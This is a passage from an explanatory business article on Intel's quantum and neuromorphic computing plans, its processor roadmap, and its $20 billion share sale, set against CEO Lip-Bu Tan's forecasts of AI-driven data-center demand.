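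Error correction can fix this by combining many physical qubits, often several hundred to a thousand, into one reliable qubit. The Dutch company QuantWare plans a processor with 10,000 physical qubits, which it says is 100 times larger than today's state of the art (QuantWare, 2026). That would be enough for roughly 10 to 30 reliable qubits, but useful chemistry calculations generally need hundreds. In the nearer term, quantum computers could help AI indirectly by producing accurate data about small molecules for training scientific models.

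Intel's own quantum hardware is at an early stage. In January The Quantum Insider reported that Intel and Argonne, an American government laboratory, had deployed a device with 12 qubits. Describing their state takes 2^12 = 4,096 numbers, so a laptop can simulate the device. Describing the state of 50 qubits would take about 18 million gigabytes.

Pat Gelsinger, his predecessor, was even more optimistic. According to Liang and Chen's *A coming quantum shock?*, he said in late 2025 that quantum computing could be mainstream within two years. Neither forecast defines "mainstream". Drug companies might well be renting time on quantum computers by 2031, but the announced machines give little reason to expect quantum computers to do much of the work in AI data centers by then.

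In late September, Lip-Bu Tan disclosed quantum investments made through his own venture fund, according to IT之家, which also notes that he said adoption depended on finding suitable uses. Intel's venture arm led QuantWare's $178 million funding round in May, according to Bloomberg's *Intel’s VC Arm Backs Dutch Chipmaker for Quantum Computers* (2026).

### Intel's products and dates

Intel's announced products fit his forecast for central processors much better than his forecast for quantum computing. In the table, 18A and 14A are Intel's newest manufacturing processes.

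| Product or project | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6+, a central processor made on 18A | Current generation, but parts are scarce | 2026 |
| 14A process | Production planned | First quarter of 2027 |
| New design for inference, possibly with a fifteenth of a GPU's power use | Described by Lip-Bu Tan in September | None given |
| Classiq's quantum software | Intel has agreed to buy the company | October 2026 |
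| Brain-inspired processor | Long-range plan | 2036 to 2041 |

The 14A date and the power-use figure come from a 16 September Wallstreetcn headline. AI Spectrum India's *intel launches advanced ai infrastructure and strategic industry partnerships* describes the Xeon 6+ as built for data centers that spread work across many processors, which is close to what agents need.

None of these entries is a quantum computer that an AI company could buy. *Intel, behind in AI chips, bets on quantum and neuromorphic processors* (2026) calls Intel's work on both kinds of processor a long-term bet. A neuromorphic chip imitates the brain's network of cells. According to Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, Lip-Bu Tan wants to spend 10 to 15 years on a new architecture that may be neuromorphic. His benchmark is the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts.

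### The $20 billion share sale

Lip-Bu Tan had already raised money from investors on the strength of the demand he was predicting. Before the August share sale, Intel (2026) told them in its second-quarter remarks that AI agents were raising the number of central processors in data centers and that it was "substantially increasing" investment. The sale raised about $20 billion, and two months later he could hardly tell an audience of investors that demand was about to fade. On the June podcast he had also set himself the goal of a tenfold return for shareholders in five to ten years, or 26% to 58% a year.

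Intel's next results supported his forecast of demand, but the company struggled to meet it. Martin reports that data center revenue grew at its fastest rate in 15 years, yet Lip-Bu Tan said he was "disappointed" that Intel hadn't been able to supply more. He blamed three setbacks that money can't quickly fix: problems with an existing manufacturing process, a shortage of substrates, and an explosion in October that killed two workers and closed a factory in Israel.

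He said Intel was using the $20 billion to improve its manufacturing capacity and expected to spend much more on equipment and components over the next several quarters. New machines in existing factories could help while processors are still scarce. A factory begun with that money would open at about the end of the period for which he forecast strong demand. Shareholders would then depend on longer-term growth, which he told the panel AI users had yet to justify.
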